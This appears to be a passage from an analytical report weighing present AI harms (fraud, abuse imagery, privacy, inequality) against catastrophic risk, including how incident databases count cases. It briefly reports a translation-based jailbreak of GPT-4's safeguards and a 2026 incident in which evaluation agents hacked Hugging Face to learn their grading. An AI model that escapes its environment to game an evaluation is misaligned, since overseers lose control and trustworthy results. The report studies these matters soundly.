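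Differences between languages can be much larger. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a machine-translated set of exam questions in 2023, it answered 85.5% correctly in English but 62.0% in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. Some of the errors may have come from the translation. GPT-4 also did better in most of the languages tested than its predecessor did in English, so the service improved for nearly everyone but remained unequal.

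Safeguards can be weaker in less common languages too. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English. When they translated each request into several languages with little training text, GPT-4 complied with at least one translation for 79% of the requests. Developers have had three years to respond to both results, so the gaps may have changed.

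Access varies more by country than by language. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Poor internet connections and low incomes explain some of this gap, and would limit use even if the models worked perfectly in every language.

Unequal access can also affect how models judge people. Xu and Li (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even when the content is equally good. They measured a bias of 67% to 82%, depending on the model. An applicant who can't afford a good chatbot, or chooses not to use one, could lose out to an equally qualified applicant who uses the same model as the employer.

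### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI is widening economic gaps concerns workers at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest:

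0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other jobs. This doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of their jobs, because the gap counts some changes twice. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes a care assistant instead, employment falls in the exposed jobs and rises in the others. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2% in the sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

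Several details suggest AI is part of the cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The fall is concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they mainly use it to support their own work. The gap also grew from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked.

Other details weaken the case. The exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for the education each job requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

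Findings elsewhere are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in exposed jobs in the US and Britain. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, so looking only at exposed jobs could have made a general slump look like an effect of AI.

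Even if AI caused the whole American gap, inequality might not have risen overall. The exposed occupations include software development, which pays well and often requires a degree. Fewer openings there would widen the gap between younger and older workers, but might narrow the gap between graduates and everyone else. So far, employers have adjusted hiring rather than base pay.

### Who gains most from AI help

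Among people who already have a job, AI has often helped the weakest performers most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond earlier studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from a language model. The agents resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average, and novices about a third more, while the most experienced gained little. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

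These results fit the payroll data better than they first seem to. In customer service, among other occupations, employment has fallen for young workers but held up for older ones. A tool that makes novices nearly as productive as veterans may also reduce the number of novices an employer needs, and studies that follow only people with jobs leave out those who weren't hired.

In a trial that Google DeepMind reported in June 2026, eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most, which widened the gap within classrooms. But Sierra Leone is one of the world's poorest countries, and gains of that size could narrow the gap between its pupils and those in richer countries.

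### What "entrenched" would require

To show that language models entrench inequality, researchers would have to find a gap that lasts for years and trace it to use of the models. A one-month difference in hiring is not enough, because people who miss out on a first job may catch up later. A biased answer from a model is also not enough unless an employer or a public body acts on it and the person affected has no equivalent chance elsewhere.

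None of the studies above establishes this. The audits tested models on invented applicants, and the experiment on human reviewers involved no real jobs. The payroll study follows employment for more than three years but can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. The tutoring trial lasted eight weeks. Scams may also leave lasting gaps, since they cause more hardship in poorer households, but researchers have not traced that difference to AI.

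The most useful missing study would follow individual workers or pupils for several years, where some got access to a model before the others, either at random or by an accident of timing. Researchers could then see whether an early advantage or setback persists once everyone has access. Such a study is still possible in much of Africa and Asia because adoption there is low.

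## Counting incidents and comparing different harms

A stolen pension, a faked nude photograph, a leaked chat history and an unfair job rejection can't be measured in a common unit. The simplest way to compare them is to count cases. Three public projects count cases involving AI, and all three depend heavily on what journalists choose to report.

### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit organisation, relies on submissions. Anyone can send in a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five criteria for that decision. The document must describe a specific event, an AI system, a causal role for that system, and either harm or a near miss, and must adequately support these claims.

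For the causal test, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is similar to assessing attributable harm, but the editors have only the documents and no comparison group. They also record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

To avoid duplicates, editors attach all reports of an event to one entry, including later lawsuits. They can also count a whole criminal campaign as one incident. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed as a single incident a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software and took about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from the Indian city of Indore in which one person lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, which also counts as one incident.

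The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has fully automated the collection and sorting of AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news feed that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. A third compares each new item with the ten most similar entries and merges those that match. The system collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a new event, so it could count a long criminal case several times.

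By September 2026 the OECD had listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. One entry from that month involved no injury, only a warning about AI threats from China's minister of state security.

The third project is MIT's AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AIID by cause, type and severity. The tracker collects no cases of its own, so when it shows the same pattern as the AIID, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

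### Which harms get counted

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 by theme:

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Self-driving cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse imagery | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
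| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, civil rights and automated official decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Fraud also dominates "malicious actors", the largest category in MIT's tracker, but much of this fraud involves fake voices and videos rather than text. TechRound reports an analysis of 346 AIID incidents from 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes and 132 fraud. Globaïa, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives a total of 362 for the same year. Totals for past years can change because editors keep adding old cases.

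The AIID's rules favour fraud because it usually has a victim, a date and a sum of money. They exclude studies that find a pattern without identifying particular cases, such as the résumé audits and the payroll study of young workers, so the database records very little inequality. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* showed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

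The rules also exclude leaks caused by ordinary security failures, even at an AI company, so the exposed database at Chat & Ask AI might not qualify. Atherton's privacy group consists largely of false images and unauthorised uses of people's faces or voices. One entry concerns a fake picture of an escaped wolf that misled authorities searching for the animal in South Korea.

An editor's choice of what to search for can also affect the counts. Of the 25 political incidents, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press for more. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur.

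### How news coverage can distort a trend

The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice the share of cases. A database built from news reports will show three times as many incidents, although actual harm has risen by only half.

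Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based count, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with AIID incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant link. Companies reported at least one collision every month, but the AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months.

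The mismatch arises partly because the AIID covers other places and leaves out most minor collisions. But anyone following its news-based record would have missed changes in the collision figures in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

A single publication can also create an apparent surge. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of the AIID to count American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The count rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas.

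Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimate from data on chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, total harm grew but harm per conversation fell. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's data to every company's chatbot. The researchers could not establish a trend for deepfake scams, because nobody knows how many people scammers try to reach and failed attempts go unreported.

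News outlets can also report incident counts drawn from earlier news stories as if they were more authoritative than they are. In February 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed the finding to a "study".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes criminal use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images as well documented, although systematic data on its scale is scarce. More news stories will not fill that gap, because they add cases without showing what share of the total those cases represent.

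### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting gave California a much better record of collisions, but the new AI laws will not do the same for everyday harms. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" from companies that supply or use AI in high-risk fields such as recruitment, and from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One person's loss to a chatbot-written scam would rarely qualify, and the developer might never hear of it.

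A biased hiring system could count as a breach of fundamental rights. But EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules for employment until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so reports about hiring software are unlikely to be common before then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will have a larger role, supervising AI built into very large online platforms and receiving some of the incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

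California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, sets a much higher threshold. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also report catastrophes, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Losses in all AI-related complaints to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million, which would be below that dollar threshold even if a single group had caused them all. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

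Older laws require companies to report some of the harms that the AI laws leave out. American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, and European law requires companies to notify regulators of many leaks of personal data, whether or not AI was involved. There is no comparable duty to report fake investment advisers or biased hiring shortlists.

### Dollars and healthy life-years

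Even in a complete count of incidents, a $2,000 theft and a $28 million theft would each add one. Economists and health researchers avoid this problem by converting harms into a common unit, usually dollars or healthy life-years. A healthy life-year is one year lived in full health, so an illness that reduces the value of a year by a fifth causes a loss of 0.2 healthy life-years.

Suppose a scam leaves someone anxious for three months, and researchers judge that this anxiety removes 20% of the value of that time. If they value a healthy year at $100,000, the distress costs:

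0.20 × 0.25 years × $100,000 = $5,000

If they had chosen 5% instead of 20%, the answer would be $1,250. Surveys can inform both the percentage and the dollar value, but neither is a fact about the victim. The result can easily exceed the money stolen.

Dollar totals understate harm to poorer victims. Researchers can correct for this by giving those victims' losses more weight, but they then have to justify the weights.

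Exposure of private data is harder to convert to a common unit, because someone whose messages were leaked but never read may not have lost any money or health. A survey could ask what people would pay to prevent such a leak, but poorer people can afford less, so their privacy would appear to be worth less.

Unfair treatment can disappear altogether when harms are added up in a single unit. If a biased model rejects one applicant and an equally good one gets the job, the first loses a salary and the second gains it. The net loss is zero in dollars and probably close to zero in healthy life-years. Neither unit measures the bias that made the decision wrong.

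Stolen money raises a similar problem because it is partly a transfer from the victims to the thieves. Suppose a gang steals $10 million and spends $3 million on staff and equipment that could have produced something useful, while banks and customers spend $1 million on precautions. If the gang's gain counts as a benefit, the fraud costs society $4 million plus the victims' distress. If it doesn't, the cost is $11 million plus the distress.

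Whether to subtract criminals' gains from victims' losses matters particularly for AI. If a chatbot cut the gang's expenses from $3 million to $1 million, subtracting its gain would make the calculated cost of fraud fall by half, although the victims had lost just as much. That is a good reason to leave out criminals' gains when judging harm to victims. A government may also leave them out because the money has gone abroad.

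MIT's tracker rates the severity of ten types of harm separately instead of converting them to a common measure. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test on ten incidents in which two expert reviewers' severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts reading the same reports differ this much, small differences in severity ratings between types of harm mean little.

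### Counting harm prevented

Language models also prevent harm, which must be subtracted from the harm they cause to find the net harm. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the company based this estimate on internal signals and millions of scam-detection conversations a month.

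"Up to" means that three is the top of a range, and even that may be too high. OpenAI probably misses more of the harmful uses than the helpful ones, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam is easier to recognise than a scammer with an innocent-looking request.

Even an exact ratio would compare conversations rather than losses. Suppose that in one month people make 3 million checks, that 1% of them would otherwise have paid a scammer $500, and that ChatGPT stops 90% of those payments:

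3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 × $500 = $13.5 million saved

Suppose also that scammers use ChatGPT a million times, and that each extra victim loses $5,000. If one use in a hundred produces an extra victim, the losses are $50 million and ChatGPT does more harm than good. At one in a thousand, the losses are $5 million and it does more good than harm, even though the ratio of uses is still three to one.

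Many people who ask ChatGPT whether a message is a scam already distrust it and would not have paid anyway, and others would have asked a relative or their bank instead. ChatGPT may also wrongly reassure some people. Researchers could measure the benefit by offering a scam checker to a random half of a bank's customers and comparing their losses with the other half's. Unlike a trial to measure the losses that AI causes, this one would not raise the ethical problem of requiring someone to commit fraud.

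The incident databases are no use here, because they record almost none of the harms that models prevent. The AIID can list a near miss when a bank clerk stops a payment to a scammer who cloned a voice, but there is no AI incident to record when a chatbot talks someone out of paying an ordinary scammer.

Without a defensible common unit, the four harms are best compared in their own terms:

| Harm | Best available figure | Level of evidence | Largest gap |
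|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $893 million in losses in 2025 complaints to the FBI that mention AI | People were hurt; experiments show an added effect only on clicks and similar actions | How much victims would have lost without AI |
| Toxic and abusive content | 1.8 million sexualised images of women posted by Grok in nine days (*New York Times*) | People were hurt, and the sudden rise points to the product as the cause | How many images showed real people without their consent, and how this affected them |
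| Privacy intrusion | 300 million messages from more than 25 million users left open by one app (404 Media) | People were exposed | How many people's messages a stranger read or used |
| Inequality | A 19% relative employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Organisations use the models, but nobody has traced a lasting gap to them | How much of the gap AI caused, and whether it will last |

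## The case for dealing with present harms first

People are losing money, privacy and opportunities now, even if no one has counted the losses well, while AI has not caused a catastrophe. Many researchers conclude that present harms should come first. That can mean spending more on them, spending less on catastrophic risk, or doing the same work in a different order. An argument for one of these isn't necessarily an argument for the others. For example, a government could fund help for fraud victims by cutting its road budget instead of its spending on catastrophic risk.

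### Who holds this view

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, criticised the push for ever larger language models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, cited the paper in an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed the letter within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and called for laws to make AI companies more transparent and accountable.

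Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter took a similar position that year in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, arguing that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI already affects. An editorial in the journal *Nature* also urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"; *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes and criticises it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with very broad abilities, to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition.

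Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set similar priorities, based on a forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. If so, they argue, entrenched bias, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, base their priorities mainly on what AI companies are already doing.

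These critics also have different harms in mind. Gebru and colleagues listed exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power, but not fraud, so a person could accept their whole case without treating scams as a high priority.

### Present harms have known victims

The most common argument is that governments should help people who are known to be suffering before they guard against a catastrophe that may never happen. Investigators can name the victims of present harms, but nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe.

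The critics have good reason to distrust estimates of extinction risk. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024, half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause such an outcome. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers are worried.

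Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally to such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a precise model. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question.

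However, being certain that a harm exists doesn't establish its size. The FBI's fraud figures, for example, can't show how much AI has added to losses, if anything. Spending on prevention also protects next year's victims, not last year's. There will certainly be some, but nobody can name them yet, just as nobody can name the victims of a possible future catastrophe.

Uncertainty about a risk doesn't justify ignoring it when the possible loss is large enough. Price and Connelly point out that hospitals run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse than testing people who don't need it. They suggest that the chance of an AI catastrophe should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which they put at about one in 10 million. The comparison is loose, because airlines make about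 100,000 flights a day, enough to measure the accident rate, while nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI to measure its risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object that those who fear catastrophe have no reliable estimate of its likelihood, but without one, nobody can show that the risk is small enough to dismiss either.

The certainty argument supports spending more on present harms where a measure is known to work, but it gives no reason to spend less on catastrophic risk. The asteroid example favours spending on research into whether the risk is real, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal.

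### Present harms allow people to learn

People usually get better at preventing a harm when they can see which measures work. A bank can test a new warning against scams and change it if customers ignore it. Nobody can observe human extinction and try again, so work to prevent it may go wrong for years without anyone noticing. The same effort should therefore achieve more against present harms.

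Gebru and Torres apply similar reasoning to research, urging scientists to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of learning from failure. Automated trading probably played a part in this sudden fall in share prices. Regulators afterwards introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

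Regulators could learn from the Flash Crash because the financial system survived it. Learning from failure this way doesn't work if the first serious mistake can't be undone. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to build the capacity to respond, they will probably be too late to act proportionately.

People can sometimes learn about a disaster before it happens. Price and Connelly describe the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier and advised against launching in freezing weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. But these engineers had designed the part that failed and knew how it would fail. Price and Connelly accept that today's experts have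 a much less direct link to the danger they predict.

AI companies now also have smaller failures to learn from. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the incident. They also note that the behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Researchers working on loss of control will get useful feedback if later failures also grow gradually, but that feedback may come too late if one failure is far worse than any before it.

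Work on present harms gets less feedback than the argument assumes. Researchers who test AI-written scams count how many people click, not how much money victims lose, and people whose chatbot conversations leak may never find out. A moderator can see how many posts a new filter removes, but not how many people it spares from abuse.

The learning argument is therefore more useful for choosing projects than for choosing between present and catastrophic harms. It supports both a randomised trial of a scam warning and a test of whether engineers can stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. It would justify tackling present harms first only if enough time remained to deal with catastrophic risk afterwards, which the argument can't show.

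### Those harmed did not choose the risk

The argument from justice is that many of the people AI harms never agreed to the risk and gain little from the technology, while its builders and investors gain most and have the most influence over which dangers get attention. If a society owes special help to people harmed by what benefits others, it should help these victims first. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

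Gebru and colleagues want the people most affected by AI to have a say in decisions about it. Their examples include immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, and artists whose work companies have taken. Some of the harms researchers have measured fit this argument less well. Older fraud victims often have savings to lose, and the young workers who may be losing jobs to AI include software developers, who are usually well paid.

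A catastrophe would also harm people who had not chosen the risk. A farmer in Malawi has no influence over an American company's safety budget, earns nothing from its products and would be no safer than its shareholders if the company lost control of a dangerous system. If people should be protected from harms that others impose on them, the farmer should be protected from catastrophe as well as from present harms.

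People who have already been harmed have a claim that possible future victims do not. They can ask whoever harmed them to stop and to pay compensation. That claim supports spending more on redress and making companies bear the cost, but it doesn't require taking money from research on catastrophic risk.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the movement to build AGI still carries the discriminatory attitudes of the eugenicists. If their history is right, it is a reason to ask which groups the builders overlook when they claim to benefit all of humanity, but it can't show that the technology's dangers are imaginary.

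### Warnings may serve the companies that make them

Critics also distrust the people giving the warnings about catastrophic risk. Some of the best-known warnings come from leaders of AI companies, which benefit if the public thinks their products are extraordinarily powerful and if politicians discuss future machines instead of current business practices. The critics conclude that people should discount such warnings and examine what the companies are doing now.

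In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

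Gebru and colleagues add that describing software as a powerful mind shifts responsibility from its builders to the software. Two writers made related criticisms after the Hugging Face incident. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objected to metaphors such as "rogue" agents. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had repeated the industry's story about how powerful the agents were.

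But a speaker's motive doesn't decide whether a claim is true. Price and Connelly advise decision makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives affect how credible the advice is. That exception matters when a warning rests on private judgement instead of evidence that others can check, so an executive's personal estimate of the chance of extinction deserves less weight.

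Not all warnings about catastrophic risk help AI companies. Sinha recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-interested companies were among the opponents of a Californian AI safety bill. The suspicion of self-interest could also apply to critics, since Mitchell was working for Hugging Face, an AI company, when she criticised the pause letter.

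One can also take loss of control seriously without excusing AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that preventing future incidents also requires better methods of control.

The interests argument supports independent testing, disclosure and liability, but it doesn't show how much money should go to either kind of risk. Whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms is a separate question that depends on evidence about budgets, laws and news coverage.

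### Defences against ordinary misuse may prevent worse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model are limited because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is planning a sale or a fraud. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, in email filters, web browsers, secure operating systems and staff training. These can stop an attack whether a person or a model wrote the message, and stronger versions could also limit attacks by terrorists or by an AI system that nobody controls. If so, spending on everyday security would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk.

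Some people who fear extinction from AI agree with part of this case. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

Measures against present harms and catastrophic risks overlap substantially in computer security. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is harder for both criminals and rogue AI agents to break into. The measures overlap much less in other areas. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening synthetic biology orders to prevent biological attacks, but this would not protect anyone from romance scams. Nor would a ban on sexual deepfakes help prevent a biological attack.

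Existing defences are also too weak to support the argument. The spam filter in the Braunschweig trial, for instance, missed almost every phishing email. No filter or browser can stop a romance-scam victim from willingly sending money, although a bank might, by delaying the payment.

Critics of the "normal technology" view doubt that society will have time to build better defences. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been gradual so far, but thinks its dangers are harder to predict than those of earlier inventions. Cars, as Thompson put it in May 2026, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that gradual effects so far don't show that AI will keep resembling past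 technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that attackers, unlike businesses, don't need to reorganise before using a new tool, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. But they argued that restricting access to powerful models would delay attackers by only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. Such restrictions also burden companies for harm that other people might cause. Stronger defences avoid both problems, but many public bodies and businesses would have to build them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that the American government has a poor record of coordinating such work.

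Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge a conflict within their programme. They call measures such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks "no regret" policies because these help whatever AI becomes. Other measures, such as encouraging competition and the release of open models, help if AI remains a normal technology, but could make AI harder to control if developers build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people.

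The resilience argument is the strongest of the five for spending more on present harms, because some of that spending also protects against catastrophe. It supports starting with defences that work against both, but not cutting research on problems those defences can't address, such as detecting an AI system that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed

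Narayanan and Kapoor have moved away from simply putting present harms first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they announced that they would write less about AI's current and near-term effects and more about the medium term. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

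After the Hugging Face incident, they admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI's hacking abilities could improve. They now want more investment in controlling AI agents and in defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. They credit the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on companies.

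*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in November. It will study how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, as well as the harms and benefits of wider use. The founders still expect institutions to limit how fast AI changes society, and they want resilience to become central to managing its risks.

Sinha still thinks fear of catastrophe is distorting policy, and complained in September 2026 that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI that month.

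## The case for giving catastrophic risks priority

The main argument for putting catastrophic risks first is based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving a thousand for certain. If AI could kill everyone, a very small reduction in that risk may be worth more than a large reduction in fraud. The argument can be made with people who might live in future centuries included, or with only people alive now.

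### Counting future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about 100 years:

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

Extinction would prevent all future human lives. If there would otherwise be 10 quadrillion of them, cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He calls this a rule of thumb because people have other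 moral aims too.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more general view called strong longtermism, on which the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, more than about a century away. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare AI safety with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes:

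0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The number of lives this saves depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future. The first three rows below use their estimates, and the last row applies the same assumptions to people alive now.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 of AI safety | Compared with mosquito nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
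| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ (humanity never leaves Earth) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 0.008 | About a third as many |

If only people alive today count, mosquito nets save lives for less money than AI safety, which costs $12,500 per life saved. That figure assumes a 0.1% probability of AI catastrophe, which Greaves and MacAskill call highly conservative, citing expert estimates of 1% to 10%. At 1%, AI safety costs $1,250 per life saved, less than mosquito nets. The choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure, unless future generations also count, in which case so many lives are at stake that the exact probability hardly matters.

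### Counting only people alive now

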